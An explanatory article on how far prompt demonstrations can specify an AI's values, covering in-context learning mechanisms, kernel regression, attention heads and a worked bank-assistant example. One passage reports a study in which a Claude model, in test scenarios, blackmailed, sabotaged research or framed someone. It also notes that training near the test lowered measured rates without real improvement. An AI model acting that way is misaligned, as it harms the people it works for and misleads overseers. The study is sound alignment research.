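# How far demonstrations in the prompt can specify values and behavior

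## What does it mean to specify behavior by example?

A language model is a program that continues a given text, called the prompt. Someone who wants particular behavior from the model can put examples of that behavior in the prompt, and the model will often continue in the same way. Researchers call this in-context learning. The examples change what the model does without changing its weights, the billions of numbers that training adjusts.

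Brown, Mann and colleagues (2020), in *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners*, brought the effect to wide attention with GPT-3, an OpenAI model with 175 billion weights. They usually gave it between 10 and 100 examples, as many as would fit. On TriviaQA, a general-knowledge quiz, GPT-3 scored 64.3% with an instruction alone, 68.0% with one example and 71.2% with a longer list. The gain is modest because one trivia question does not contain the answer to another, so the examples can do little more than show what sort of text should come next.

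People now hope for more than that. A company might show its assistant a handful of honest answers and expect it to be honest. Whether this works depends a good deal on what "honest" has to cover and on what the model had already learned.

### How a model reads a prompt

The model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given the tokens so far, it assigns a probability to every token that could come next. As the survey *In-context Learning with Retrieved Demonstrations for Language Models* (2024) sets out, multiplying the probabilities of the tokens in a passage gives the probability of the whole passage. To produce an answer, software picks the next token according to the probabilities, adds it to the text and runs the model again. The model processes examples in the prompt the same way as any other earlier text.

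Earlier text affects the next token mainly through a mechanism called attention, the core of the transformer design that *Attention Is All You Need* (2017) introduced. At each position in the text the model computes three lists of numbers, or vectors: a query, a key and a value. It compares the query at the current position with the keys at earlier positions, turns the results into weights that add up to one, and takes the weighted average of the values. In symbols,

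$$\text{Attention}(Q,K,V)=\text{softmax}\left(\frac{QK^{T}}{\sqrt{d_k}}\right)V$$

where $QK^{T}$ holds the comparisons, $d_k$ is the length of the key vectors, and the softmax turns scores into weights. An earlier passage whose keys match the current query closely therefore contributes more to what comes next. The arithmetic resembles that of a kernel estimator, a statistical method that predicts by averaging over similar past cases. But a large model stacks many of these operations, and nobody can read its behavior off the formula. The survey post *In-Context Learning* found no consensus on the overall mechanism. Some researchers think the model recognizes a task it met in training, others that it runs something like a learning algorithm as it reads.

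How a model responds to a prompt also depends on how far its developers have trained it. *The Persona Selection Model* (Marks, Lindsey and Olah, 2026) describes the two usual stages. In the first, pre-training, the model learns to predict text such as books, code and web forums, which produces a base model. A base model will not necessarily answer a question. *In-Context Alignment* (Han, 2023) points out that web pages often list a question beside related ones, so a base model may respond to a question with several more.

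A researcher can specify behavior by writing a few exchanges in which a question gets a helpful reply, adding the real question at the end, and letting the model continue. Marks and colleagues mention an early prompt of fourteen helpful conversations that turned a base model into a rudimentary assistant. Getting a model to behave as intended through the prompt alone is called in-context alignment, and Han found that about nine well-chosen examples aligned a base model surprisingly well.

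Developers mostly rely on the second stage, post-training, which adjusts the weights so that the assistant's replies fit their preferences. A post-trained model therefore has trained dispositions, which are things it tends to do when the prompt does not push it either way. For instance, it may decline certain requests or add a caveat. These dispositions make the effect of examples harder to assess. If a post-trained model behaves honestly when the prompt contains eight honest answers, it might have behaved honestly without them, and only a run without the examples can show whether they made a difference.

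A demonstration, or shot, is a worked example that pairs an input with the response someone wants. The new input is the case the model must then answer.

### When examples are enough

In learning theory, a set of examples is called a specifying set if only one function in a given class fits all of them (Lozin, Razgon and colleagues, 2017, *Specifying a positive threshold function via extremal points*). The number of examples needed depends on the class. Suppose a landlord accepts only tenants who meet all of ten yes-or-no conditions, which have 1,024 possible combinations of answers. If the landlord's rule could be any pattern of acceptances and refusals, an observer needs to see all 1,024 decisions, because omitting any one leaves two patterns that fit the rest.

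Now suppose the observer knows that the landlord gives each condition a weight and accepts anyone whose total exceeds a threshold. Eleven decisions are enough: one acceptance of a tenant who meets all ten conditions, and ten refusals of tenants who each miss exactly one. The landlord's rule is the same as before, but the observer needs fewer examples because they know more about which rules are possible.

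The strict definition is of limited use for a language model because nobody can write down the class of possible rules, so a behavioral definition has to replace it. Demonstrations specify a behavior when the model, after reading them, acts as intended on new inputs, including inputs unlike the ones shown. The specification is the full pattern of intended behavior, including all the cases that no demonstration covers.

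Under this definition, the demonstrations do not have to rule out every alternative, because the model may lean towards the right one anyway. Si, Friedman and colleagues (2023) point out in *Measuring Inductive Biases of In-Context Learning with Underspecified Demonstrations* that with few examples, most tasks remain open to several readings. In-context learning can then succeed only if the model's own leaning happens to suit the task, or if something else in the prompt supplies one that does. However, good behavior on cases like the demonstrations is not enough to meet the definition.

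How demanding it is to specify behavior by example depends on what the demonstrations are meant to convey. The least they can convey is a format or style, such as the length of a reply, its tone or the kind of label to put at the end. In *Rethinking the Role of Demonstrations*, Min, Lyu and colleagues (2022) showed that models can appear to learn a task from examples while picking up little more than this. When they replaced the correct labels with random ones, performance on classification and multiple-choice tasks barely fell across 12 models, including GPT-3. The models benefited from seeing the set of possible labels, the kind of text to expect and the layout. Those models are old, and the result does not show that newer ones ignore labels. Examples still work most dependably for format, though. Anthropic's *Prompting best practices*, which covers its recent Claude models, lists examples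 among the most reliable ways to steer format, tone and structure.

Demonstrations might also convey a policy, which is a way of handling cases similar to the ones shown, or a value, which should govern even cases that look little like the examples. A policy and a value can produce identical behavior on similar cases, so a test that uses only similar cases cannot distinguish them.

Research on training, where examples change the weights, provides some evidence that examples can demonstrate a behavior without conveying the value behind it. In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) tested a Claude model in invented scenarios that tempted it to blackmail someone, sabotage research or frame someone for a crime. Training it on roughly 10,000 transcripts in which an assistant resisted very similar temptations reduced the rate of misbehavior only from 22% to 15%. Transcripts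 in which the assistant also reasoned about ethics reduced it to about 3%. Training on scenarios close to the test could also lower the measured rate without reducing misbehavior on separate audits. Prompts may well work differently because they don't change the weights, but it would be odd to assume that a few demonstrations in a prompt convey a value when thousands in training can fail to.

### The bank's assistant

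An invented case makes the difference easier to see. A bank deploys an assistant, and its prompt contains eight demonstrations. In each one a customer asks about mortgages, and the assistant recommends one and mentions that the bank earns a commission on it. At least three rules fit all eight:

- disclose commissions on mortgages;
- disclose whatever the law requires;
- be honest about any conflict of interest.

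Suppose the law requires this bank to disclose commissions on mortgages and insurance, and nothing else. Two new customers write in. The first asks which home insurance to buy, and the bank earns a commission on the policy it would recommend. The second asks whether her friend is right that she should move her savings to a rival bank. The bank earns no commission in that case, but it would like to keep her money.

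| Rule the model follows | Question about insurance | Question about the friend's advice |
|---|---|---|
| Disclose commissions on mortgages | No mention of the commission | No mention of the bank's interest |
| Disclose whatever the law requires | Mentions the commission | No mention of the bank's interest |
| Be honest about any conflict of interest | Mentions the commission | Mentions that the bank gains if she stays |

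The first rule is a narrow policy. The second is broader, but its scope depends on the law. If the legislature repealed the disclosure requirement, an assistant following this rule would stop making disclosures about mortgages too. Only the third is a value in the sense above, and only the question about the friend distinguishes it from the other two. A bank that tested its assistant only on mortgages and insurance could approve it without finding out which of the last two rules the assistant was following.

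All eight answers contain a sentence about a commission, and the model may simply learn to include one. It would then tell customers that the bank earns a commission on products where it earns none, which none of the three rules requires. The demonstrations do nothing to discourage this, because they include no case where disclosure would be out of place. Anthropic advises varying examples to keep the model from picking up unintended patterns like this one.

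Si and colleagues ran experiments with the same structure. In one, every review labeled 1 was a positive movie review and every review labeled 0 was a negative restaurant review, so the label could stand for sentiment or topic. They then tested the model on cases where the two readings disagree, such as a positive restaurant review. Demonstrations are underspecified when two or more rules fit them equally well, and the bank's eight demonstrations are underspecified in three ways.

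Adding more demonstrations may not help much if they still fit several plausible rules. *Out of Support, Not Out of Reach* (2026) compared two pools of ten examples each, for tasks such as matching a company with a person connected to it. The examples in one pool fitted several plausible rules, while those in the other pointed more clearly to one. The second pool gave higher accuracy with two, four or eight examples in the prompt, and the gap generally grew with the number of examples.

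### Prior, posterior and log-odds

Probability theory gives a way to keep count of what demonstrations contribute. The prior is how probable a rule is before anyone takes the demonstrations into account, and the posterior is how probable it is afterwards. For two competing rules it is easiest to work with odds, the ratio of their probabilities. Bayes' theorem, in the form that the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Bayes’ Theorem* (2003) gives for comparing two hypotheses, multiplies the prior odds by the likelihood ratio, which is how much more probable the evidence is under one rule than under the other. Taking logarithms turns the multiplication into addition:

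posterior log-odds = prior log-odds + log of the likelihood ratio

With base-2 logarithms, the unit is the bit, and each bit of evidence doubles the odds. Arbital's *Bayes' rule* recommends this scale because it lets you add independent pieces of evidence.

To use made-up numbers, if the honesty rule starts out four times less probable than the mortgage rule, its odds are 1 to 4, or −2 bits. Both rules lead the assistant to disclose a mortgage commission, so a demonstration of this is equally probable under either. It has a likelihood ratio of 1, whose logarithm is 0, so eight such demonstrations leave the honesty rule at −2 bits. If a ninth demonstration, in which the assistant discloses a commission on insurance, is eight times as probable under the honesty rule, it adds 3 bits. The total is then +1 bit, or odds of 2 to 1, so this one demonstration raises the honesty rule's probability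 from 20% to about 67%.

The zeros are correct only if the choice of topic carries no information, which may not be true. If someone with honesty in mind would have picked a mortgage for only half of the demonstrations, each mortgage case counts one bit against the honesty rule, and eight of them take it from −2 bits to −10, or odds of 1 to 1,024. For a bank that wanted honesty, the eight demonstrations would then be worse than none. Adding the bits is also valid only if each demonstration is independent evidence, and eight rewordings of one conversation should count for less than eight different conversations.

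This arithmetic can be useful even if the model doesn't perform it. *Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering* (Bigelow, Wurgaft and colleagues, 2025) uses the same sum to predict how a model's behavior shifts as demonstrations are added to its prompt. In that account the prior comes from training, so two models trained differently could be given the bank's eight demonstrations and still answer the customer with the insurance question differently.

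## Does a model answer by looking up similar examples?

Perhaps the simplest account of in-context learning is that the model finds the demonstrations most similar to the new input and copies their responses. A shopkeeper with no theory of pricing might likewise price an item by remembering what similar items sold for. On this account, a demonstration affects the answer only through its response and how similar its input is to the new one, so the model makes no use of any principle behind the demonstrations.

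The account has a good deal of support, mostly from tests in which models sort text into categories, but some of its predictions are wrong.

### Averaging over examples

Statisticians have had an exact version of this idea since 1964, when Nadaraya and Watson each published the estimator that now has their names. Suppose the examples have inputs $x_1,\dots,x_n$ and labels $y_1,\dots,y_n$. The prediction for a new input $x$ is

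$$\hat{y}(x)=\frac{\sum_{i=1}^{n}K(x,x_i)\,y_i}{\sum_{i=1}^{n}K(x,x_i)}$$

The kernel $K$ is a function that scores how similar two inputs are. The numerator multiplies each label by its example's similarity to the new input and adds up the results. Dividing by the total similarity gives a weighted average of the labels. If the label is 1 for "disclose the commission" and 0 for "don't", the prediction lies between 0 and 1 and can serve as a probability of disclosure.

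Kernels usually have a bandwidth, which sets how far from the new input an example can lie and still influence the answer. *Understanding In-Context Learning on Structured Manifolds* (Shen, Hsu and colleagues, 2025) uses the Gaussian kernel, $K=\exp(-\|x-x_i\|^2/h^2)$, where $h$ is the bandwidth. If $h$ doubles, an example at distance $2d$ counts as much as one at distance $d$ did before.

The attention formula in the previous section has the same form. For a single query $q$, with keys $k_i$ and values $v_i$, it becomes

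$$\frac{\sum_i \exp(q\cdot k_i/\sqrt{d_k})\,v_i}{\sum_i \exp(q\cdot k_i/\sqrt{d_k})}$$

The terms match up one by one:

| Kernel average | Attention |
|---|---|
| New input $x$ | Query $q$ at the last position |
| Example input $x_i$ | Key $k_i$ |
| Label $y_i$ | Value $v_i$ |
| Similarity $K(x,x_i)$ | $\exp(q\cdot k_i/\sqrt{d_k})$ |
| Division by total similarity | Division inside the softmax |
| Bandwidth | Scale of the scores (larger scores, narrower bandwidth) |

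*Interpretable Tabular Foundation Models via In-Context Kernel Regression* (Miftachov, Charron and Valentin, 2026) describes attention as the Nadaraya-Watson estimator with an exponential kernel. It also notes that a transformer computes queries and keys in different ways, so the score is not a true distance, and an example identical to the new input may not get the highest score.

Suppose three demonstrations have similarity scores of 2, 1 and 0 with the new input, and labels of 1, 0 and 0. The exponentials of the scores are about 7.39, 2.72 and 1, which add up to 11.11. Only the most similar demonstration has a label of 1, so the prediction is 7.39 divided by 11.11, or about 0.67. If the prompt also includes ten demonstrations that have little to do with the new input, each with a score of 0 and a label of 0, each one adds 1 to the denominator. The prediction then falls to 7.39 divided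 by 21.11, or about 0.35, even though the best match is still in the prompt.

Doubling every score, which amounts to narrowing the bandwidth, makes the prediction fall less as demonstrations are added. It is then 0.87 with three demonstrations and 0.75 with thirteen.

A transformer can carry out this calculation. Shen and colleagues designed one that computes the Gaussian version exactly. Its earlier layers work out the distances, and its last layer takes the average. When they trained transformers to predict the values of smooth functions from examples, the attention scores in the last layer closely tracked a Gaussian kernel.

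Miftachov and colleagues took a model that makes predictions about tables of data and replaced its last stage with an explicit weighted average of the labels shown. On 55 datasets, it performed about as well as existing models. So averaging barely hurts performance once the earlier layers represent the examples well. But in both cases the models had trained on exactly this sort of problem, whereas language models train on ordinary text.

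### Why training on text might lead to averaging

Nobody designed language models to average labels, so it is fair to ask why training would produce anything of the kind. Han, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *Explaining Emergent In-Context Learning as Kernel Regression*, offer an argument from probability. (The first author is Chi Han, not the Han who wrote *In-Context Alignment*.)

They treat training text as the output of many hidden Markov models, one for each task. A hidden Markov model moves at random between states that nobody can observe and emits a token at each step. The demonstrations in a prompt all come from one task, and an ideal predictor would use Bayes' theorem to infer which task it is and answer accordingly. According to their theorem, the ideal predictor's answer approaches a kernel average of the labels as the number of examples $n$ grows. With probability $1-\delta$, the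 gap between the two is roughly

$$\eta^2\epsilon_\theta+\sqrt{\frac{1}{n}\ln\frac{4m}{\delta}}$$

where $m$ is the number of different tokens. The second term halves each time the number of examples quadruples. The first term does not shrink at all. It depends on $\epsilon_\theta$, which measures how far the task's text differs statistically from the training text as a whole, and on $\eta$, a bound on the size of the matrices that represent a passage. For an unusual task, then, the ideal answer and the kernel average could stay apart however many examples the prompt contains.

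The kernel in the theorem compares passages by what they imply about the text that follows, so two passages with few words in common can still count as similar.

The proof assumes that the examples are independent draws from a single task and that the separator between them, such as a line break, reliably signals a fresh start. It also assumes that any two tasks differ enough for the examples to distinguish them, despite the artificial joins in the prompt. Real language does not come from hidden Markov models, though this kind of simplification is common in theoretical work.

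A bigger gap is that the theorem describes an ideal predictor, not a transformer. Han and colleagues call the match with attention a "loose analogy". They support it by arguing that computing the ideal answer directly takes a chain of matrix multiplications that grows with the number of examples, while a transformer has a fixed number of layers. A kernel average needs only one layer of attention if earlier layers have done the preparation.

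Han and colleagues tested the idea on GPT-J, an open model with 6 billion parameters that was already small in 2023. Each layer of a transformer runs several attention calculations in parallel, called attention heads, and GPT-J has 448 of them across 28 layers. For each head, they treated its attention to the demonstrations as a set of similarity weights, used those weights to average the labels, and compared the result with GPT-J's actual answer. When the task was to classify sentences from movie reviews as positive or negative, the best head's prediction matched GPT-J's answer 89.2% of the time. On five other tasks, the best head for each matched between 63% and 84% of the time.

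These figures are somewhat inflated, because the researchers picked the best of 448 heads after seeing the results. When they used one head for all six tasks, the figures ranged from 62% to 82%. A match also doesn't show that the head produced the answer, because the head could be attending to labels that agree with an answer the rest of the model has already computed.

### Disabling the heads

Switching heads off tests more directly whether they matter. Yu and Ananiadou (2024), in *How do Large Language Models Learn In-Context?*, did this with GPT-J and Llama-7B. They had the models classify sentences using "foo" and "bar" as labels, so that the models couldn't rely on what they had learned about words like "positive". Each prompt had two examples of each class, followed by a new sentence. In each model they identified the 12 heads that mattered most, about 1% of the heads in Llama-7B and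 3% in GPT-J. Disabling such heads cut average accuracy over five datasets from 87.6% to 24.4%.

The 24.4% accuracy is below the 50% expected from guessing between two labels because it comes from disabling only the heads that promote the correct label. Six of the heads promote "foo" and six promote "bar". In Llama-7B, disabling the "foo" heads reduced accuracy from 86% to almost zero when "foo" was correct, and raised it from 89% to 99% when "bar" was correct. The model had mostly lost the ability to answer "foo", but the experiment does not show whether it could still tell the two kinds of sentence apart.

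Yu and Ananiadou interpret these heads as two-tower systems, a design used in search engines. One network, or tower, turns a search query into a vector, another turns each document into a vector, and the system ranks documents by how well the vectors match. In the language model, earlier layers gather each demonstration's content at the position of its label. The attention head's key matrix encodes that content, its query matrix encodes the new input, and its value matrix passes on the label. If this is right, training has given the head a similarity metric, a learned rule for which features make two inputs similar.

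Part of the evidence comes from a test in which researchers gave GPT-2 Large a toy prompt that labeled words of affection "bar" and number words "foo". They translated the key and value vectors inside one attention head into the nearest words in the model's vocabulary. The value vectors translated to variants of the labels, such as "Bars" and "Foo". The key vectors translated to words related to the examples. For instance, the key for "love" gave "kisses" and "happiness".

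They also swapped the two labels in the sentence prompts, so that the correct answer changed from "foo" to "bar". The "bar" heads' attention to "bar" labels rose by 91% in Llama-7B and 86% in GPT-J, while the content of the values showed no consistent trend. This suggests that the comparison step determines the answer, which fits the lookup account.

The account also explains a known bias towards whichever label is more common in the prompt. When Yu and Ananiadou removed one of the two "foo" examples, total attention to "foo" fell and attention to "bar" rose. The ten irrelevant demonstrations in the worked example had a similar effect.

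### Comparing models with simple learners

Researchers can also test whether a model behaves like a program that looks up examples, without examining the model's internals. In *The Alchemy of Thought*, Narnoli and Surdeanu (2026) compared three language models (GPT-4o-mini, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and Qwen-7B-Chat) with two standard classifiers on six datasets. One classifier was nearest-neighbor, which takes a majority vote among the closest examples. The other was logistic regression, which fits a weight to each feature of the text. For each new input, a separate program picked up to 30 similar examples, and the language models and classifiers all received the same ones.

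On a dataset of news articles, all five learners were right 88% or 89% of the time with ten examples. GPT-4o-mini also gave largely the same answers as nearest-neighbor, with a kappa of 0.87, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. But two classifiers this accurate would have a kappa of about 0.7 even if their mistakes on the four news categories were unrelated, so 0.87 is weaker evidence of similar behavior than it looks. Overall, the models were slightly closer to nearest-neighbor than to logistic regression.

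How closely the models matched nearest-neighbor depended heavily on the examples. On movie reviews, nearest-neighbor reached 72% with ten examples, while the language models reached 90% or more. GPT-4o-mini's kappa with nearest-neighbor was only 0.44. Agreement tended to be higher on datasets where human raters judged the examples more relevant to the new input. That pattern rests on only six datasets, but it fits Narnoli and Surdeanu's explanation that a model with poor examples relies instead on what it learned in training.

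The model may still be looking up examples, but with a different measure of similarity. The program that picked the examples probably matched reviews by topic more than by sentiment. A language model that compared reviews by sentiment would outperform nearest-neighbor and often disagree with it. A low kappa is therefore evidence against the model using the program's measure of similarity, but not necessarily against lookup.

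*In-Context Learning with Long-Context Models* (Bertsch, Ivgi et al., 2025) tested models on Banking-77, a set of customer messages that fall into 77 categories. When the prompt had room for only one demonstration, choosing one that shared words with the new message raised accuracy by 51.5 percentage points over choosing one at random. With 1,500 demonstrations, the advantage was 4.9 points. If models answer by looking up similar examples, we would expect something like this, because 1,500 random messages include about 20 from each category, and some of those will be close to the new message even without selection.

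Bertsch and colleagues then restricted which demonstrations could attend to each other, while letting the new input attend to all of them. When each block of 50 demonstrations could attend only to itself and a few other blocks, the model kept 95% of its accuracy. Accuracy should have fallen a lot if the model were building an overall picture of the task from the whole set. Adding more blocks of the same size helped a great deal. They conclude that long prompts help mainly by giving the model more relevant examples to retrieve. The demonstrations did need to attend to some others, however, since accuracy collapsed when the blocks held fewer than ten.

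Most of these results come from versions of Llama-2, a 2023 model with 7 billion weights. Bertsch and colleagues also tried a similar task on Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama 3.1 405B, leading models in 2024. Accuracy leveled off fairly early, and some of the gain came from learning which labels were valid.

### Order and wrong labels

The order of the demonstrations can change a language model's answers, but it can't change the result of the Nadaraya-Watson formula, which is a ratio of two sums. Bertsch and colleagues shuffled the demonstrations and counted how many answers changed. That share fell as prompts grew, and with 1,000 demonstrations it was less than half what it was with 10. But grouping the demonstrations by label, so that all the examples of one category came together, did more harm in longer prompts. It lowered accuracy by 25.7 points with 1,169 demonstrations from a dataset with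 151 labels.

Lookup can partly explain why the order of demonstrations matters. Models encode the position of each token, and position affects attention scores, so recent demonstrations can count for more. When Yu and Ananiadou removed the positional part of the calculation from their 12 heads, accuracy varied 23% less between orderings in Llama-7B and 11% less in GPT-J. Much of the remaining variation presumably arises in earlier layers, where the representation of each demonstration includes some information from the text before it. The same demonstration can then have a different key in a different place, so the model has no single fixed kernel to average with.

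Wrong labels are a more serious problem. If the labels are random, a weighted average of them contains no information about the right answer, and accuracy should fall to chance. But in Min and colleagues' experiments, described in the previous section, random labels lowered scores by an average of only 2.6 points in classification and 1.7 in multiple choice. Some models kept more than 90% of the benefit of demonstrations even when every label was wrong. Han and colleagues concede that their theory explains neither this result nor the effects of demonstration order.

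How can the same kind of model depend on "foo" and "bar" heads in one experiment and shrug off random labels in another? Zhao, Ye and colleagues (2024), in *Unveiling In-Context Learning*, proposed that it depends on two things: whether the model recognizes the task, and whether any of the demonstrations are similar to the new input. To check for recognition, they looked inside the model for a word that names the task. When the demonstrations paired countries with their capitals, the word "capital" came top of the list at one layer of Llama-2-7B. When "foo" and "bar" replaced the capitals, it disappeared. They tested eight models with up to 40 billion weights and found four patterns:

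| | Similar examples in the prompt | No similar examples |
|---|---|---|
| Model recognizes the task | Uses both prior knowledge and the similar examples' labels | Relies on prior knowledge |
| Model does not recognize the task | Copies the similar examples' labels | Fails, and tends to repeat the first example's label |

Min and colleagues mostly tested familiar kinds of task with randomly chosen demonstrations, so their experiments fall largely in the top right cell. Yu and Ananiadou's experiments with meaningless labels belong in the bottom row, where a model has little to use except the demonstrations.

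Zhao and colleagues also tried an extreme case from the top left cell, in which one of the six demonstrations was the new input with the wrong label. A pure lookup system would repeat the wrong label. The smaller models tended to do so, while the larger ones more often relied on what they had learned in training. These models are all old now, so the balance between lookup and prior learning may well have shifted, but the distinction explains why the earlier experiments seemed to conflict.

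### Gradient descent, function vectors and induction heads

One rival account is that the model does a kind of training as it reads. The standard way to train a model is gradient descent, which repeatedly adjusts the weights by small amounts to reduce the error on the examples. On this account, attention layers can have the same effect on the answer as a few such adjustments, even though the model's weights stay fixed.

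In the simplest case this is nearly the same as lookup. Suppose the prediction is $w\cdot x$, where $w$ is a list of weights that all start at zero. One step of gradient descent on the squared error, with step size $s$, gives

$$w=s\sum_i y_i x_i,\qquad\text{so}\qquad w\cdot x=s\sum_i y_i\,(x_i\cdot x)$$

The prediction is again a sum of the labels weighted by similarity, but without the division. With more steps the two accounts differ, because later steps respond only to the errors that remain. In a kernel average, ten copies of one demonstration count ten times as much as one, but once a fitted function gets that demonstration right, further copies change nothing.

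Narnoli and Surdeanu review the debate over whether in-context learning works by gradient descent. Theorists proved that transformers can carry out gradient descent for linear models. Critics then found only a weak correlation between gradient descent and in-context learning in practice, and pointed out that the hand-built weights in the proofs differ from those of trained language models. Others found that transformers that solve linear problems behave more like Newton's method, which needs far fewer steps. Narnoli and Surdeanu's own comparison slightly favors nearest-neighbor, but they note that a gradient-based learner more complex than logistic regression might have come closer. Transformers can carry out gradient descent, but there seems to be little sign so far that language models do so with ordinary text.

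The other two proposals concern particular attention heads, and *Which Attention Heads Matter for In-Context Learning?* (Yin and Steinhardt, 2025) tested them against each other. An induction head looks for an earlier occurrence of the current token and copies the token that followed it. If every demonstration has a colon before its label, an induction head at the final colon will attend to all the earlier labels. This is a crude kind of lookup, since it matches on the token just before the answer and may not depend on what the examples are about.

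A function vector, which some researchers call a task vector, is a compact summary of the task that certain attention heads produce from the demonstrations. If researchers extract it and add it to the model's calculations on a prompt without useful demonstrations, the model will often perform the task. This differs from lookup because once the model has summarized the task as, say, "give the opposite of the word", it no longer has to compare the new word with the ones in the prompt.

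Yin and Steinhardt disabled induction heads and function-vector heads separately in 12 models with 70 million to 7 billion weights. On tasks with ten demonstrations, disabling function-vector heads reduced accuracy much more than disabling induction heads, and the difference was greater in larger models. Because some heads score fairly high on both measures, Yin and Steinhardt repeated the test excluding those heads. In models with over a billion weights, disabling the remaining induction heads then reduced accuracy about as little as disabling random heads.

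The two kinds of head are still related. Training records for seven of the models show that many function-vector heads began as induction heads, and that none changed in the opposite direction. *Emergent Symbolic Mechanisms Support Abstract Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2025) also describes "symbolic induction heads", which attend mainly to the last item of each example and whose output can be thought of as function vectors.

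Yang, Cho and Inoue (2025), in *Localizing Task Recognition and Task Learning in In-Context Learning*, divided attention heads by what they contribute to the answer. Some push the model towards the set of labels in use, such as "positive" and "negative", and others push it towards the correct label in that set. In Llama-3-8B, disabling the top 3% of the first group cut the share of answers that were valid labels from nearly 100% to about 20%. Disabling the top 3% of the second group left most answers valid but lowered accuracy by around 30%. Most induction heads helped the model recognize the label set, which may be why earlier studies found them so important.

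This division fits poorly with the lookup account. Yu and Ananiadou propose that one head compares the new input with the demonstrations and retrieves the matching label. But Yang and colleagues found that the heads that attend most to the demonstrations' labels have little effect on which label the model chooses, and that the heads that do affect the choice attend mainly to the new input. The choice still depends on the demonstrations. When Yang and colleagues scrambled the letters of the example texts, disabling the heads that affect the choice made hardly any difference, which suggests that these heads had been using what the examples said. Earlier layers may have already carried that information over to the new input. If so, the model still compares the new input with the demonstrations, but the comparison is spread over many layers and harder to find.

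### What survives of the lookup account

The evidence for lookup is strongest when the model's prior knowledge helps little, as with arbitrary labels, and the prompt contains something relevant to the new input. Under those conditions, similar examples influence the answer more than dissimilar ones, and the model favors common labels over rare ones. A large random set of examples can also mostly make up for a lack of careful selection. The Nadaraya-Watson formula describes all of this fairly well, but it is too simple to be a literal description of a language model. The order of the examples changes how the model represents them, and on a familiar task the model can answer correctly even when all the examples are mislabeled.

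It is less clear how much of this applies when a model writes an open-ended reply instead of choosing a label from a list. Bertsch and colleagues found that picking similar examples helped less when the task was to summarize conversations, and sometimes did worse than picking at random. Yang and colleagues had models write short reviews with no demonstrations in the prompt, and added the output that each group of heads produces when demonstrations are present to the models' calculations. The output of the heads that choose the right label improved the reviews much more than the output of the heads that recognize the label set, the reverse of their result in classification. Both results are from models with at most 34 billion weights.

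How well demonstrations work for the bank in the previous section depends largely on whether the model already has the behavior the bank wants. Honesty about commissions is a familiar idea, so a few demonstrations might be enough to elicit it, even if the new question is about something else. But no model could guess a house rule such as sending every complaint about overdraft fees to one particular branch, so that rule has to come from the prompt. If the bank relies on demonstrations to convey it, it matters a lot whether any of them resembles the new complaint.

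## What decides which examples count as similar?

A kernel average needs a rule for scoring similarity, and the same demonstrations can lead to opposite answers under different rules. Suppose a customer asks a bank's assistant which mortgage to take, and the bank earns more on some mortgages than on others. The demonstrations include a mortgage question with no conflict of interest and a savings question with one. A person could defend treating either as the closer match. Which one a language model treats as closer depends mostly on its training, though the prompt can have some influence.

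### A matrix that sets similarity

Statisticians call the search for a good similarity rule metric learning. Ordinary distance treats all the features of an input alike. *Kernel Regression with Sparse Metric Learning* (2017) describes a common alternative, which puts a matrix $M$ into the squared distance:

$$d(x,x_i)^2=(x-x_i)^T M\,(x-x_i)$$

If $M$ is the identity matrix, this is ordinary distance. A larger entry on the diagonal makes differences in the corresponding feature count more. Metric learning picks the $M$ that gives the smallest error when the method predicts each example from the others.

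Attention contains a matrix of the same kind. An attention head computes keys with one matrix, $W_K$, and queries with another, $W_Q$. Leaving aside the constant $\sqrt{d_k}$, the similarity score is then

$$(W_K x_i)^T(W_Q x)=x_i^T M x,\qquad M=W_K^T W_Q$$

The score is a product rather than a distance, but $M$ serves the same purpose in both. *Supervised Learning with In-Context Prediction* (2025) points out that classic Nadaraya-Watson regression scores similarity only by geometric distance, whereas attention learns its matrix from the answers it has to predict.

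To see how much this matters, describe each of the bank's questions by two numbers. One records the topic (1 if the question is about mortgages), and the other records the norm at stake (1 if the bank has a conflict of interest). The prompt contains two demonstrations:

| | Topic | Norm at stake | Response |
|---|---|---|---|
| New input: which mortgage should I take? | 1 | 1 | ? |
| Example A: what papers do I need for a mortgage? | 1 | 0 | No disclosure |
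| Example B: should I move my savings to a rival bank? | 0 | 1 | Discloses the bank's interest |

Let $M$ have 2 and 0.2 on its diagonal and zeros elsewhere. Example A then scores 2 and example B scores 0.2. The exponentials are about 7.39 and 1.22, so A gets 86% of the weight and the assistant discloses the bank's interest with a probability of 14%. Swapping the two diagonal entries of $M$, with the demonstrations and the question unchanged, gives B 86% of the weight, so the assistant will probably disclose.

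The relative sizes of the entries in $M$ determine which features count, and their overall size sets the bandwidth. Doubling both original entries raises A's share to 97%, and halving them lowers it to 71%. Overall size matters only because the softmax exponentiates the scores. If the weights were proportional to the scores, A would get 91% however much the entries were scaled.

### How pretraining shapes the matrix

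*In-Context Learning with Transformers* (Collins, Parulekar and colleagues, 2024) works out which $M$ training should produce in a simple model with a single attention layer. Each training prompt contains $n$ examples of a numerical function, with random noise added to the labels, and the layer has to predict the function's value at a new input. Because the function changes from one prompt to the next, the layer can't succeed by memorizing one and can only learn a way of averaging that works well across all the functions.

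The best bandwidth balances two kinds of error. A wide bandwidth averages many labels, so the noise mostly cancels out, but the average includes distant examples whose true values may be quite different, which causes a systematic error called bias. A narrow bandwidth has less bias but relies on only a few labels, so the prediction varies more with their noise, an error called variance.

If every function in training is constant, a distant example is as informative as a near one, so the best $M$ is zero, which makes the layer average all the labels equally. If the functions change very rapidly, distant examples only add error, and the layer does best using only the nearest one.

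Between these extremes, the answer depends on the functions' Lipschitz constant $L$, the fastest rate at which they can change, and on the variance of the noise, $\sigma^2$. Collins and colleagues proved that the size of the best $M$ grows with

$$\Lambda=\frac{nL^2}{\sigma^2}$$

For functions made of two linear pieces, with inputs in $d$ dimensions, the size of $M$ lies between $\Lambda^{1/(d+2)}$ and $\Lambda^{2/(d+2)}$, up to constant factors. The bandwidth therefore narrows when the functions change faster (larger $L$) or the prompt has more examples, and widens when the labels are noisier. The adjustment is gradual. In five dimensions, doubling $L$ raises the lower bound by about 22% and the upper bound by about 49%. In experiments with trained layers of this kind, the size of $M$ changed with all three quantities in the predicted direction.

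The bandwidth a layer learns in training can be wrong for a later prompt. In one experiment, the test functions were cosine waves of a certain steepness. A layer trained only on straight-line functions with the same maximum steepness (Lipschitz constant) predicted the waves well, while layers trained on cosine waves ten times as steep, or a tenth as steep, did badly. Matching the steepness of the functions therefore mattered more than matching their shape. A layer trained on gentler functions averages too widely and has too much bias, while one trained on steeper functions doesn't average enough to remove the noise.

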